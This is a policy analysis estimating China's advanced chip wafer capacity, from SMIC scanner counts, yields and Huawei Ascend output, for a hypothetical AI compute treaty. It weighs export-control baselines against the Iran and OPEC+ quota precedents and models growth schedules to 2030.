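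The center estimates that Chinese companies bought about 90 of the 1980i in 2024 and 89 in 2025, for more than €11.6 billion. The 2024 number matches the one Fedasiuk and Torres derived from sales shares, and the implied price of €65 million per machine is plausible. ASML's published accounts don't break sales down finely enough to confirm either number. WinFuture adds that nobody knows how many of the machines are still in use. In *Lithography War*, the pseudonymous lithography engineer @lithos_graphein (2026) puts the number in operation at about 350, which would mean that almost none has been retired.

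An exact count of suitable immersion scanners would not establish SMIC's capacity, because memory makers and fabs making 28 nm chips use them too. If all of the nearly 300 suitable machines printed 7 nm wafers, at 2,000 a month each, they could produce almost 600,000 a month. SMIC would need 30 of them to reach the 60,000 wafers a month in the SemiAnalysis forecast, or ten to reach Nikkei's 20,000. The highest and lowest estimates therefore differ over where about 20 machines are and what they print, or about 33 machines at the slower rate of 1,200 wafers per scanner.

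A scanner's model number is also a less reliable guide to its performance than it used to be, because Chinese fabs have been upgrading the 1980i beyond its original specification, according to OODA Loop's *China boosts AI chip output by upgrading older ASML machines*. Import counts also miss scanners made in China, though there are few for now. Killian (2026), in *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift*, puts them at about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. TrendForce (2025) reported that SMIC has tested a domestic machine designed for 28 nm chips on 7 nm-class work. If the 20 machines expected in 2027 performed as well as ASML's, they would add enough hidden capacity for another 40,000 wafers a month, but first-generation machines are unlikely to perform that well.

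Imported lithography machines are still the best equipment to count from outside. Counts of other imported equipment are already less reliable because Chinese fabs buy more of it from domestic suppliers. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmap examined* puts the domestic share of Chinese fabs' purchases in 2025 at more than 40% for etching and deposition equipment, but only 18% for lithography, most of it for older processes and packaging. ASML probably has the best view of the lithography machines. Its engineers often do the roughly six-monthly maintenance in China, according to the American Enterprise Institute, and @lithos_graphein describes machine data that the fabs themselves cannot see.

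### SMIC's accounts

SMIC reports its total capacity every quarter. At the end of September 2026 it had capacity for 1.117 million wafers a month, measured in 200 mm equivalents, according to the *Economic Observer*. A 300 mm wafer has 2.25 times the area of a 200 mm one, so this equals about 496,000 wafers a month at 300 mm. SMIC gives no separate figure for its advanced processes. The SemiAnalysis forecast of 60,000 wafers a month would be 12% of that total and Nikkei's 20,000 would be 4%, and either would be consistent with SMIC's published accounts.

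Idle capacity can't fully explain the gap between Nikkei's figure, which is for output, and SemiAnalysis's, which is for capacity. SMIC's accounts show overall utilisation of 97.3%, which leaves idle capacity equivalent to only about 13,000 large wafers across the whole company. Even if all of it were on the advanced lines, a capacity of 60,000 wafers would mean output of about 47,000, while Nikkei's figure is only a third of that capacity.

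Estimates based on equipment purchases can count machines as capacity before they are ready for production. SMIC's Zhao Haijun told analysts early in 2026 that the company had bought some key equipment in advance but couldn't get the supporting equipment, so the purchased equipment might not form production lines that year. If the missing equipment is what export controls restrict most tightly, the error would be largest on the advanced lines.

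Zhao also expected SMIC's total capacity to grow by about 40,000 large wafers a month during 2026. For the SemiAnalysis forecast to hold, 15,000 of those would have to be at 7 nm or below. To rise from Nikkei's 20,000 to 60,000 within the year, SMIC would have to devote the entire expansion to advanced chips, but Tom's Hardware expects much of it to go to older processes. A tripling is also hard to believe because SMIC's third-quarter capital spending fell to $1.09 billion when equipment arrived late, according to the *Economic Observer*.

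Utilisation percentages are inexact. Hua Hong, for example, reported 102.9% for the third quarter of 2026. Utilisation can exceed 100% because companies calculate capacity from an assumed mix of products, and the actual mix may take less machine time. Advanced wafers that need many extra passes take more machine time, which lowers the utilisation a fab can reach.

Satellite images add little to the accounts. They can show that a building exists, roughly how much floor space it has and, with several images, when construction stopped. Patel and colleagues describe very large new cleanrooms (the filtered halls where chips are made) being built across Huawei's network. But from above, a cleanroom for 28 nm chips looks much like one for 7 nm chips, and an empty cleanroom looks like a full one. Images are most useful for checking that a list of factories is complete.

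### What teardowns show about the processes

Analysts can also buy a Chinese phone, take out the processor and examine it under an electron microscope. This teardown shows how closely the transistors are packed and often which factory made the die. It is the best evidence about the quality of SMIC's processes, but it reveals almost nothing about how many chips SMIC makes.

SMIC calls its successive processes N+1, N+2 and N+3. Calling N+2 a 7 nm process is less controversial than calling N+3 a 5 nm process. When N+2 appeared in Huawei's Kirin 9000S phone processor in 2023, Patel, Ahmad and Xie judged it "a true 7nm process in terms of density", comparable to the one TSMC had introduced in 2018. They expected N+3 to arrive in 2025 or 2026 as a true 5 nm process, with more than 130 million transistors per square millimetre.

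N+3 arrived on time but seems to have fallen short of that description. A teardown of the newer Kirin 9030 found higher density but a significant efficiency gap against foreign chips. Lee (2026) classes N+3 as 7 nm in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*. Its closest TSMC counterpart would then be N6, an improved 7 nm process, rather than N5. Nikkei's sources described what SMIC was developing as "5-nanometer-like". In *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing*, Stokel-Walker (2026) describes a process approaching 5 nm-class.

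Any estimate of China's 5 nm-class capacity depends heavily on how N+3 is classified. China may have no such capacity in production under Lee's classification, while the more generous one counts every line that runs N+3. None of the estimates in the table separates N+3 wafers from N+2 wafers, so the only usable category is "7 nm and below", which includes both. Negotiators could avoid the dispute over labels by specifying transistor density or naming the processes.

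If SMIC converts lines from N+2 to N+3, the same scanners will finish fewer wafers a month, because the higher density takes more passes per wafer. Patel, Ahmad and Xie expected lithography for a 5 nm-class process to cost 55% to 60% more without EUV than with it. Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that Chinese fabs need 1.5 to 2 times as many scanner hours per wafer as TSMC. After a conversion to N+3, estimated capacity in wafers could fall even if SMIC makes as many transistors as before, or more.

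### Yield

Capacity estimates depend on yield only if they start from finished chips, but yield determines how many working chips the capacity can produce. Public descriptions of SMIC's yield are 20%, "good" and, according to some commentators in 2023, 10%, but most of them refer to different things.

Patel, Ahmad and Xie rejected the 10% figure on three grounds. Their contacts in China put SMIC's defect density at about 0.14 per square centimetre, roughly twice TSMC's. Microscope images from the Kirin 9000S teardown showed clean, regular structures, which a troubled process rarely produces. Phones with the chip also performed much alike, whereas a manufacturer desperate for usable chips would have loosened its tests and let more variation through. They admitted that none of this was conclusive, because a teardown only examines chips that passed and the contacts' remarks were hearsay.

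In early 2025, CSIS's sources put SMIC's yield of fully functional chips at about 20%. In the defect model used for the share calculations, a density of 0.14 defects per cm² gives a yield of 83% for a 137 mm² phone processor, but only 39% for the 665 mm² die of the Ascend 910C. So SMIC could have a good yield on phone processors and a poor one on AI chips with the same process.

That still leaves a gap between 39% and 20%. Some dies have no defects but run too slowly or use too much power, and Patel, Ahmad and Xie considered the rate of such failures the most important unknown. To explain the whole gap, SMIC would have to reject about half of its defect-free dies for this reason, which is a lot. The true defect density on large dies may also have been worse than the contacts said. Usable yield is higher than the yield of fully functional chips, because Huawei can still sell some imperfect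 dies. A range of 20% to 40% for usable 910C dies would cover both accounts.

There is less evidence for N+3. The American Enterprise Institute gives yields "as low as 20 percent" for SMIC's 5 nm process, at a cost 40% to 50% above TSMC's, but doesn't specify the die size. A 20% yield would be very poor for a phone processor, but for a large AI die it would be no worse than what CSIS heard about N+2.

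### Working back from the chips

The remaining method works back from the number of finished chips to the wafers needed to make them. For Huawei's AI processors in 2026, it gave nearly 8,000 wafers a month. Comparing this figure with estimates of total capacity requires adding the wafers used for other companies' AI chips and for the phone processors that share SMIC's lines.

If the other Chinese designers, which account for about a fifth of domestic AI computing production, get as much computing power from each wafer as Huawei does, AI chips take about 9,700 wafers a month. The phone estimate assumes that Huawei needs 50 million processors a year. At 137 mm² per processor and the same defect density that gives a 20% yield on 910C dies, a wafer supplies about 330 good phone processors. Every 10 million processors more or fewer a year would therefore change the estimate by about 2,500 wafers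 a month.

| Case for 2026 | AI wafers a month | Phone wafers a month | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 910C dies came from TSMC's stockpile | 4,100 | 12,600 | 16,700 |
| SMIC made all the dies | 9,700 | 12,600 | 22,300 |
| As above, but N+3 has twice the defect density | 16,400 | 17,600 | 34,000 |

These totals are close to Nikkei's figure and well below 60,000. The calculation leaves out tablets, computers, server processors, car chips and the wafers SMIC uses for research, so the true number is probably somewhat higher. It would also miss dies that SMIC has made but Huawei hasn't yet packaged, and that stock could be large if HBM is as scarce as most analysts believe.

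A different check supports the same conclusion. Patel and colleagues' baseline forecast assigns at most 20,000 of SMIC's 60,000 wafers a month to Ascend dies. The remaining 40,000 or more would be enough for nearly 160 million phone processors a year. Huawei used about 190 million a year before Washington cut it off from TSMC, according to Patel, Ahmad and Xie, and it sells far fewer phones now. Patel and colleagues also believe that Huawei uses shell companies to have its server processors and network switches made at TSMC, so those would not account for the remaining wafers.

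Other AI chip designers could use some of the space but say they can't get it. In *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, Liang and Li (July 2026) described SMIC's limited capacity as a more immediate constraint than chip design on China's attempt to replace Nvidia. By November, customers had taken nearly all of the advanced capacity for the first half of 2027. A company with 40,000 wafers a month to spare for AI chips would not normally turn AI customers away, even if many of them were also short of memory. The scarcity is easier to explain if SMIC had fewer complete lines, though it doesn't disprove the SemiAnalysis estimate.

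All three totals also depend on how many processors Huawei makes, a number that comes largely from differing reports of its plans. Epoch's 1.5 million processors contain 3 million dies, while the American Enterprise Institute's target of 1.6 million dies would make only 800,000 processors with two dies each. If the lower target is right, the estimate of wafers used for Huawei's AI chips falls by roughly half.

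### Factories under other names

Estimates of SMIC's capacity leave out the Huawei-linked fabs, and Huawei's spending on chipmaking equipment suggests that those fabs could add a lot. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei spent $7.3 billion on equipment in 2024, up 27% from 2023 and from almost nothing in 2022, which made it the world's fourth-largest buyer.

In 2025 the Financial Times reported that one plant dedicated to Huawei's AI chips would start production by the end of the year and two more in 2026, according to a summary in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. Together, the three plants could exceed SMIC's capacity on similar lines at the time. The Financial Times could not establish who owned the plants, and Huawei told the newspaper that it had no plans for its own fabs.

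Later reports describe more modest operations. According to TrendForce's summary, Nikkei's sources said in February 2026 that PengXinWei was a research base with pilot lines for Huawei and that Dongguan Guangmao was aiming for chips more advanced than 10 nm. Tom's Hardware wrote at about the same time that SMIC was still the only Chinese company able to make 7 nm-class chips. A pilot line may process a few hundred or a few thousand wafers a month, but it can grow quickly if the building and equipment are already there.

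Export controls have made these plants harder to count because they gave Chinese companies a reason to buy equipment under one name and use it under another. CSIS's sources said that SiEn, Pensun and Huawei's fab in Dongguan had legally acquired etching, deposition and inspection equipment that SMIC could not buy. SiEn and Pensun had told their American suppliers that they would use the equipment only for chips less advanced than 14 nm. They then sold equipment to SMIC in a deal completed in early 2025. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the US House Select Committee on the CCP, also found that substitute companies received equipment that restricted firms could not, and that the rules barred sales of advanced DUV scanners only to particular Chinese companies.

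An analyst who assigns machines to the company that imported them will therefore underestimate SMIC's capacity and credit SiEn and Pensun with capacity that has moved elsewhere. If the analyst has already estimated SMIC's capacity from its output, adding the importers' equipment counts the same machines twice.

Estimating wafer output from chip counts avoids this problem because it includes Huawei processors no matter which fab made them. The totals of 17,000 to 34,000 wafers a month already include any dies from Huawei-linked plants that ended up in the AI processors and phones counted. If those plants were making tens of thousands more wafers a month, Huawei would have to be either stockpiling dies, which is possible, or selling many more chips than anyone has noticed. Capacity that has been built but isn't running would not show up in chip sales.

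### Real disagreement and a defensible range

Most of the figures in the table do not contradict one another, because they measure different things. CSIS reported a target, UBS probably reported yearly additions, and the American Enterprise Institute calculated the output that scanners would allow if nothing else limited production. Kessler estimated the number of finished AI processors. None of these figures measures how many advanced wafers China can process now.

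Nikkei's figure conflicts with the SemiAnalysis series. Both refer to around the turn of 2025 and 2026, but Nikkei's figure is less than half of SemiAnalysis's. Nikkei's figure also covers the whole country, while SemiAnalysis's covers only SMIC, so the gap for SMIC alone would be even larger. SMIC's later utilisation suggests that unused capacity is too small to explain the difference. The most likely explanation is that the SemiAnalysis model includes equipment that SMIC had bought but could not yet run as complete lines. Nikkei's sources may also have been out of date or have counted only part of SMIC's production. They were anonymous, and nobody has published how they reached their figure.

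For installed capacity in late 2026, a negotiator could defend any figure from 20,000 to 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below. China could cite SemiAnalysis for the top of the range, and the United States could cite Nikkei for the bottom. The chip-based totals, equipment delays and queue of customers all suggest a figure in the lower half. About 35,000 would be a reasonable starting point for negotiation, because it would allow for some growth since Nikkei's report and for the products that the chip-based totals omit.

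The defensible range for wafers that become AI chips is about 4,000 to 16,000 a month, or up to 20,000 if SMIC has been making dies well ahead of the memory supply. This range includes the Huawei-linked fabs, but the range for installed capacity does not. If the three plants now match SMIC's 2025 capacity, as the Financial Times forecast, they would add 20,000 to 45,000 wafers a month to China's capacity, depending on which estimate of SMIC's capacity was right.

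## Whether output held down by export controls is a fair baseline

China's AI chip output is low partly because of export controls imposed by the countries it would negotiate with. A quota based on that output would preserve the effect of those controls even if governments later lifted them. Chinese negotiators would almost certainly object, and the strength of their objection would depend on what they proposed instead.

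### Four baselines

Recent output is what a producer made in a chosen year, and installed capacity is what its equipment could process. A no-controls baseline is an estimate of what the producer would have made if nobody had restricted its supplies. A need-based baseline ignores production and divides the quota by each country's share of, for example, AI computing demand, economic output or population.

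The table applies each of them to 2026, with Huawei standing for China and Nvidia for everyone else, except in the capacity row.

| Baseline | China's quantity | China's share in wafers | China's share in computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent output | 93,000 wafers; 0.88 million H100-equivalents | 26% | 4% |
| Installed capacity | 420,000 wafers a year | 8% | 1% |
| Output without the memory limit | 5 million Ascend 910Cs; 4 million H100-equivalents | 48–71% | 15% |
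| Need, by population | No production figure | 17% | 17% |

The capacity row uses 35,000 wafers a month for China, from the middle of the defensible range, and assumes for illustration that TSMC, Samsung and Intel can together process 400,000 a month at 7 nm and below. China's share of wafers would be 5% at the bottom of its capacity range and 13% at the top. The calculation includes lines that make phone chips on both sides. If China counted all its advanced lines and its rivals counted only the wafers that went into Nvidia's chips, China's share would be 62%. Much of the dispute over a capacity baseline would therefore be about which foreign lines to include.

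China has about 17% of the world's people and a similar share of its economic output at market exchange rates. A 17% quota would be more than four times what Huawei makes if measured in computing power, but about a third less than Huawei uses if measured in wafers. A quota based on demand would be harder to set. About 10% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in China, but export controls held down purchases as well as production, so unrestricted demand would have been higher. A quota based on population would also give India slightly more than China, but India has no fab making AI chips, so it would have to sell its quota or leave it unused.

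### What the estimate without the memory limit assumes

The no-controls row comes from a forecast that Patel and colleagues published in September 2025. They expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks of HBM in 2026. Each Ascend 910C needs eight, so Huawei could make 250,000 to 300,000 processors without foreign memory. They calculated that Huawei could make more than 5 million, at least 17 times as many, if every advanced logic die could be paired with memory.

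Huawei's actual shortfall is smaller, because Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million processors for 2026 includes those with foreign or slower memory. Patel and colleagues assumed no smuggling and considered slower memory unsuitable for leading models. Their lower figure still looks about right for processors with Chinese HBM, since Epoch estimates 240,000 of those. Five million processors would be a little over three times Huawei's total output.

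The higher figure is also uncertain. Five million 910Cs contain 10 million dies. At a 20% yield, SMIC would need 52,000 wafers a month to make them, probably more than all its advanced lines can process. In the forecast's baseline scenario, Ascend chips get at most 20,000 wafers a month, so more than half of the dies would have to work. These two cases produce the range of 48% to 71% in the table. With 20,000 wafers a month and a 20% yield, Huawei would get only 1.9 million processors.

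Someone would also have had to supply 40 million stacks of HBM, three times what Chinese firms had stockpiled by the time the US controls took effect. In 2024 Samsung had HBM to spare because it had failed to win business from Western chip designers. By late 2026 foreign buyers had booked nearly all of the following year's supply, so Huawei would have had to outbid them, which might have reduced Nvidia's output. CXMT could in principle make tens of millions of stacks with less than half of its wafer capacity, according to Patel and colleagues, but in 2025 it had not yet installed the equipment to convert its lines.

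The most important assumption is that only the memory controls are lifted. Without any of the controls since 2019, SMIC might have bought EUV machines and made better chips. But Huawei could also have kept ordering from TSMC, and Chinese cloud companies could have bought Nvidia's best processors. China would have had much more computing power, but TSMC would have processed many of the wafers in Taiwan, and they would count towards its baseline. SMIC might have made fewer AI chips than it does now. *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) reports that Chinese customers provided 90.8% of SMIC's record revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and that their demand grew faster than demand overall. Some of these customers would probably have gone elsewhere if they could. An estimate that lifts the memory controls but keeps the barriers to TSMC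 and Nvidia is therefore unusually favourable to Chinese production.

### Beijing's likely argument

Chinese officials have not publicly made a case about wafer quotas, as far as is known. Their complaints about export controls suggest an argument with four premises:

1. A quota should reflect what a producer is able to make.
2. Export controls have kept China's output below what its factories are able to make.
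3. The governments that imposed the controls would be parties to the quota and would benefit from a low Chinese baseline.
4. No party should gain in a treaty from its own earlier restriction of another party.

It would follow that negotiators should raise China's baseline to offset the controls.

The evidence for the second premise is good for memory. According to Patel and colleagues, Beijing asked Washington in trade talks to relax its controls on HBM but did not ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC, as one would expect if Huawei had more dies than it could use. The premise explains the whole shortfall less well, because CXMT's poor yields would limit production for some time even if it could buy any equipment it wanted.

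According to Ma, Xiang Ligang, who heads a technology institute in Beijing, told the state newspaper Global Times that domestic substitution was "an unstoppable trend" whether Washington tightened or eased its controls, and that the gap with foreign technology was no longer wide. Beijing would find it awkward to make that argument at home while telling negotiators that the controls had deprived China of most of the output it would otherwise have had.

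Most of the moral force comes from the fourth premise. It resembles the legal principle that nobody may profit from their own wrong, but it goes further because it also covers lawful restrictions. It would also apply to China, which has cut off exports of rare earth minerals and magnets to the United States in response to American measures. If a similar restriction reduced production at a foreign fab during the baseline year, that fab's government could demand a correction on the same grounds.

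### The reply

The United States would answer that its controls were lawful security measures, since a country may refuse to sell technology that could strengthen a rival's armed forces. China disputes this and filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization in December 2022. The United States responded that its national security was not a matter for the organisation to judge.

Even if the controls are lawful, that mainly shows that Washington owes China no compensation for them, not that a new treaty should preserve their effects. The security case for the controls also becomes weaker once a treaty limits Chinese production directly and lets inspectors check it. Washington has also bargained with the controls, which makes it harder to present every one of them as purely a security measure. According to Patel and colleagues, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that allowing Nvidia to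 resume sales to China was necessary to restart Chinese shipments of rare earths.

A better objection is that nobody can observe what would have happened without the controls. Estimates of the effect of lifting one limit for one year range from 1.9 million to more than 5 million processors, depending on SMIC's yield and how many wafers it assigns to Huawei. If all the controls were removed, it is uncertain whether output would even rise or fall. Each government could commission a model that supported its own position, and inspectors could not resolve the disagreement by visiting a factory.

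Washington could also argue that compensating China would reward the build-up that the cap is meant to stop. That depends on whether the total is fixed. Suppose negotiators capped Huawei and Nvidia together at their 2026 total of 23.9 million H100-equivalents and gave Huawei 15%. Huawei could then make 3.6 million, four times its current output, but Nvidia would have to cut its output by 12% to keep the total unchanged. If Nvidia made no cut, raising Huawei to 4 million would increase the total by 13%. To compensate China, the United States would therefore have to accept either a higher cap or lower output from Nvidia.

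The objection is strongest against a capacity baseline, because a fab could permanently increase its quota by finishing another line before the counting date. A baseline based on future output would similarly give producers a reason to rush wafer production. An estimate of what past output would have been without export controls avoids both problems, because nothing a company builds from now on would change it.

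### Hard cases

If export controls only had to be lawful for the reduced output to count as a fair baseline, the United States could lower China's quota by issuing another rule. For example, it could stop sales of an essential chemical to SMIC a month before the baseline year. Negotiators could prevent this by disregarding any control introduced after the talks began. But that would concede part of Beijing's fourth premise, and the United States would then have to explain why the same reasoning should not apply to a control from 2022 or 2024.

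Beijing's argument is weak when applied to the 2.9 million dies that Huawei obtained from TSMC in breach of the controls. They show what TSMC could make, so the first premise gives China no claim to them. If the controls had never existed, Huawei's orders would have been legitimate, but TSMC would still have processed the wafers. A production baseline for China should therefore exclude these dies under either side's reasoning.

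Equipment is more difficult because it is already in use in Chinese factories. Japanese and Dutch controls often came six months after American ones or not at all, and Chinese companies used the gaps to order years' worth of machines, according to Patel and colleagues. Those purchases were lawful. Other restricted machines could reach China through third countries, because neither Japan nor the Netherlands had matching controls on re-exports. SiEn and Pensun told American suppliers that the equipment they were buying was for older chips, and then sold equipment to SMIC. One production line could contain machines from all of these sources, and might stop if any one machine were removed.

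Under the first premise, the whole production line counts because it works. Washington could answer that no party should gain from its own breach, and Beijing could not easily dismiss this argument because it is close to the fourth premise. Beijing's best response would be that American export law never bound China.

Washington would still have a practical reason to count the line. If declaring a machine reduces a fab's quota, the fab has a reason to hide it, and inspectors lose track of existing capacity. Negotiators could include such lines in the baseline and separately punish the companies responsible. That would reward the breach to some extent, but an undeclared line would be worse for the cap.

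### Iran's oil quota in 2016

Oil exporters have already had to set a baseline for a producer under sanctions. Sanctions over Iran's nuclear programme cut its oil production sharply between 2012 and 2015. When the sanctions eased in early 2016, OPEC members were trying to agree on production limits, which Saudi Arabia would accept only if Iran did too. Iran stayed away from a meeting in Doha that April and the draft agreement collapsed, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy at Columbia University. DW's *OPEC to cap oil production at 32.5 million bpd* reports that Iran wanted to return to its pre-sanctions level of 4 million barrels a day.

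In November 2016 OPEC agreed on cuts of about 4.5%. Most members calculated theirs from their October 2016 production, but Iran used its 2005 production of 3.975 million barrels a day, its highest since 2000 (Khatinoglu 2016, *Iran's OPEC quota*). This gave Iran a limit of 3.797 million. It had produced only 3.69 million in October, so the agreement let it increase production, by 90,000 barrels a day according to OPEC figures reported by John Kemp of Reuters. With the October baseline that most other members used, Iran's limit would have been about 3.52 million. The 2005 baseline therefore raised its limit by roughly 270,000 barrels a day, or 8%.

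Argus Media's *Compromise and promise in Vienna* (2016) concluded that Iran had won acceptance of the principle that it should regain its pre-sanctions output before having to accept restraint. This is the closest precedent for Beijing's argument. OPEC also made allowances for other disruptions. Angola could use its September output as its baseline because maintenance had reduced production in October, and Libya and Nigeria were exempt because of unrest.

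Iraq, however, asked for an exemption because of its war against Islamic State and did not get one. It gave in after finding itself isolated, according to Argus Media. Iran had more bargaining power because the failed talks in Doha had shown that Saudi Arabia would not limit production unless Iran did too. Kemp says the old baseline let Iran claim that OPEC respected its pre-sanctions share and Saudi Arabia claim that Iran had accepted a cut. The 8% adjustment was small enough to make both claims plausible.

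Iran took a harder line after the United States restored sanctions in 2018. Its oil minister said it would not cut output "even by a single barrel" while the sanctions lasted. The other producers reportedly exempted Iran from a joint cut of 1.2 million barrels a day, according to the Crisis Group.

### The OPEC+ capacity review

In November 2025 OPEC+, which includes Russia and other exporters outside OPEC, approved a method for measuring each member's capacity. OPEC stated that the results would serve as the reference for 2027 production baselines. According to Argus Media's *Opec+ agrees mechanism to set new production baselines* (2025), capacity means the average output that a country could reach within 90 days and sustain for a full year, allowing for planned maintenance. The business publication Enterprise reported that every member's quota would then be the same percentage of its capacity.

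The American consulting firm DeGolyer and MacNaughton was to assess 19 of the 22 OPEC+ members. Russia, Iran and Venezuela, all under US sanctions, objected to an American assessor, according to Business Recorder's *OPEC+ members to undergo annual oil capacity audit under new plan*. OPEC+ planned to have a non-American firm assess Russia and Venezuela, and chose to use Iran's average production from August to October 2026 instead.

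The rule for Iran nearly reversed the 2016 settlement, because it used recent output under sanctions instead of output from before them. The United States and Iran then went to war, and an American blockade made it hard for Iran to sell its oil. In October, one of the three months in the formula, Iranian production fell to its lowest level since the 1980s (Johnston 2026, *OPEC+ Data Deck (November 2026)*). Applied as written, the rule would give Iran a baseline that its adversary had pushed down. Iran has been exempt from OPEC+ production targets for years, so it might lose nothing at first, but the low baseline would matter if the exemption ended.

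OPEC+ has not yet used the capacity findings to set quotas. OPEC's secretary-general had called the assessment "independent and objective", according to *OPEC+ facing tricky talks on 2027 output, capacity targets* (Hürriyet Daily News). Iraq nevertheless rejected its preliminary capacity figure of 4.9 million barrels a day as too low, and Kazakhstan also disputed its result. *OPEC+ fails to make progress on key 2027 decisions as rifts emerge* (Astakhova, Ghaddar and Lawler, 2026) reports that on 29 November 2026 the group postponed the decision, probably until June 2027.

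The assessors also had incomplete information. War had delayed expansion projects and some members had not supplied their data, 杨 reports in *报道：美伊冲突打乱OPEC+扩产节奏，产能审查推迟至11月中旬*. The United Arab Emirates had already left in May after failing to get a quota it thought matched its larger capacity. If oil exporters cannot agree on an outside measure of capacity, China and the United States are unlikely to find it easier with chip factories.

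The OPEC+ definition would still be useful. For SMIC, it would count lines that could start within 90 days and run for a year. It would exclude machines that lack supporting equipment with a delivery time of 16 to 24 months, which favours a figure nearer 35,000 wafers a month than 60,000. The objection to American assessors would probably recur, and one way to address it is OPEC+'s plan to have another firm apply the same definition.

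### Where oil and chips differ

OPEC raised Iran's limit by 8% on the basis of what Iran had produced before the sanctions. China has no comparable record, because TSMC made Huawei's Ascend processors before the United States cut Huawei off in 2020. Beijing would be relying on a model to justify a request for at least three times Huawei's current number of processors.

However, the United States was not a member of OPEC. Iran's rivals in the cartel benefited from the US sanctions but had not imposed them, so the 2016 deal did not settle whether a party should gain from its own restrictions. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands might all be parties to a wafer quota. If they were, China would have a stronger complaint than Iran did, and the countries that introduced the controls would have to grant the concession.

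Saudi Arabia also had a financial reason to compromise, because production cuts raise the price of oil for every exporter. A chip cap might raise prices too, but higher profits would not compensate a government worried about a rival's military power. Kemp believed the 2016 deal rested on a tacit understanding that Iraq would exceed its limit. A treaty meant to prevent dangerous AI could not tolerate that as easily. The Saudi energy minister praised the capacity review because it "rewards those who invest in their upstream", meaning in oil production, but a chip quota that rewarded investment in new fabs would undermine its purpose.

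A correction like Iran's would need a measurable quantity that the controls had reduced less than finished chips. The number of AI wafers SMIC has processed might work, since it would include wafers used for any stockpiled dies that still lack memory. If SMIC has been processing 20,000 AI wafers a month for Huawei, its baseline would be 240,000 a year instead of the 93,000 inferred from finished chips, and nobody would have to estimate what would have happened without controls. If SMIC instead used the spare lines for phone chips because memory was short, the correction would be much smaller. SMIC's production records would show which it did.

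## What room to grow could mean

China would want the right to later exceed whatever baseline it accepted. That right could take at least six forms, each of which would burden the other producers differently.

| Form of growth room | What China could do | Cost to other producers |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed yearly increase | Process, say, 20% more wafers each year | No cut, but the world total rises |
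| Rising share of a constant total | Take more of the same number of wafers | An equal cut |
| Date for parity | Reach its rival's quota by a set year | A cut, unless the total rises |
| Exempt minimum | Process a set number of wafers outside the cap | None at first |
| Freedom to improve | Get more computing power from each wafer | None, and they can do the same |
| Review clause | Ask for more on a set date | Whatever they agree to |

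An exempt minimum would avoid much of the argument about the baseline. Estimates of China's AI wafers for 2026 run from about 48,000 to 192,000 a year, so an exemption of 200,000 would cover all of them. At Huawei's current 9.5 H100-equivalents per wafer, 200,000 wafers would yield 1.9 million H100-equivalents, or 8% of what Nvidia makes. But other countries would ask for the same exemption, and a foundry as good as TSMC could make nearly 18 million H100-equivalents from the same number of wafers. Stating the exemption in computing power would be safer.

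A review clause gives China little assurance of growth unless the treaty also specifies what happens when the parties disagree. Scher and colleagues propose a review conference every three years, but amendments would require consensus on an Executive Council whose first members would be the United States and China. If such an agreement took effect in 2027, the first review would come in 2030, and the United States could block any increase. China's position would be much stronger if its quota rose automatically unless both governments agreed to stop it.

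Even under a flat quota, the number of chips in use can grow until as many wear out each year as the factories make. Assuming a working life of four years, Huawei's stock of processors in use would level off at about 3.5 million H100-equivalents if production stayed at 0.88 million a year. The draft by Scher and colleagues lets the Executive Council limit yearly production, with the aim of replacing old chips and allowing "modest expansion", but it doesn't specify how much expansion counts as modest.

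### Three schedules to 2030

The schedules below start from estimated wafer use in 2026, with Huawei's 93,000 wafers representing China and Nvidia's 260,000 representing everyone else. The quota takes effect in 2027. The rates of increase are illustrative.

| China's wafers per year | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% more each year | 93,000 | 112,000 | 134,000 | 161,000 | 193,000 |
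| Share of a constant total rises by 3 points a year | 93,000 | 104,000 | 114,000 | 125,000 | 135,000 |
| Parity in 2030 within a constant total | 93,000 | 114,000 | 135,000 | 156,000 | 177,000 |

The yearly increase gives China the most wafers and raises the total by 28%, but China doesn't reach parity because Nvidia keeps its 260,000. Under the rising share, China reaches 38% of the total in 2030 and Nvidia loses 16% of its wafers. Parity within a constant total would require Nvidia to lose 32%. If Nvidia refused any cut, parity would require China's quota to grow by 29% a year to reach 260,000, and the total would rise by 47%. That would be hard to reconcile with a treaty meant to slow the growth of AI computing.

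Memory supply would determine when China could use the extra wafers. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could make just under 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 if it had only Chinese-made HBM. That would take about 105,000 wafers at the 2026 rate, less than any of the three schedules allows for that year. In an optimistic case Epoch considers for 2030, China starts 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026, and Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents. Those would need at least 1.3 million logic wafers, more than six times the largest quota in the table. China should therefore prefer small increases at first and large ones later. Equal increases would give it quota it might not be able to use at first, then limit its production once its memory makers caught up.

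### China's expansion targets

The schedules are far below what Beijing reportedly wants. KrASIA's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output*, a republished Nikkei report, says China wants to raise output from fewer than 20,000 advanced wafers to 100,000 within one to two years. One of Nikkei's sources said China also aims to add another 500,000 by 2030. These figures are almost certainly monthly, since 20,000 a year would be too few for Huawei's AI processors alone. Tom's Hardware treats 500,000 as the total for 2030, but Nikkei's wording suggests up to 600,000.

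Both targets include wafers for phones and other products. If AI chips keep their current share of output, a fivefold increase would mean 465,000 AI wafers a year by 2028. That is more than Huawei and Nvidia together use in 2026, so it would not fit within a constant total, however that total was divided. The 2030 target would be a thirtyfold increase, to 2.8 million AI wafers a year, and the most generous of the three schedules allows 7% of that. To meet the targets, China would have to more than double its output every year.

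Chinese production probably can't reach 600,000 wafers a month, because that would take all the suitable immersion scanners China is known to have bought, including those now making other chips. An executive at a foreign equipment maker that supplies SMIC told Nikkei that it would be hard to expand very quickly under the equipment restrictions. The industry also has a broader goal, set by thirteen company executives, of 80% self-sufficiency in chips by 2030, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Targets 80% Chip Self-Sufficiency by 2030* (2026). China could meet that goal largely with older kinds of chips.

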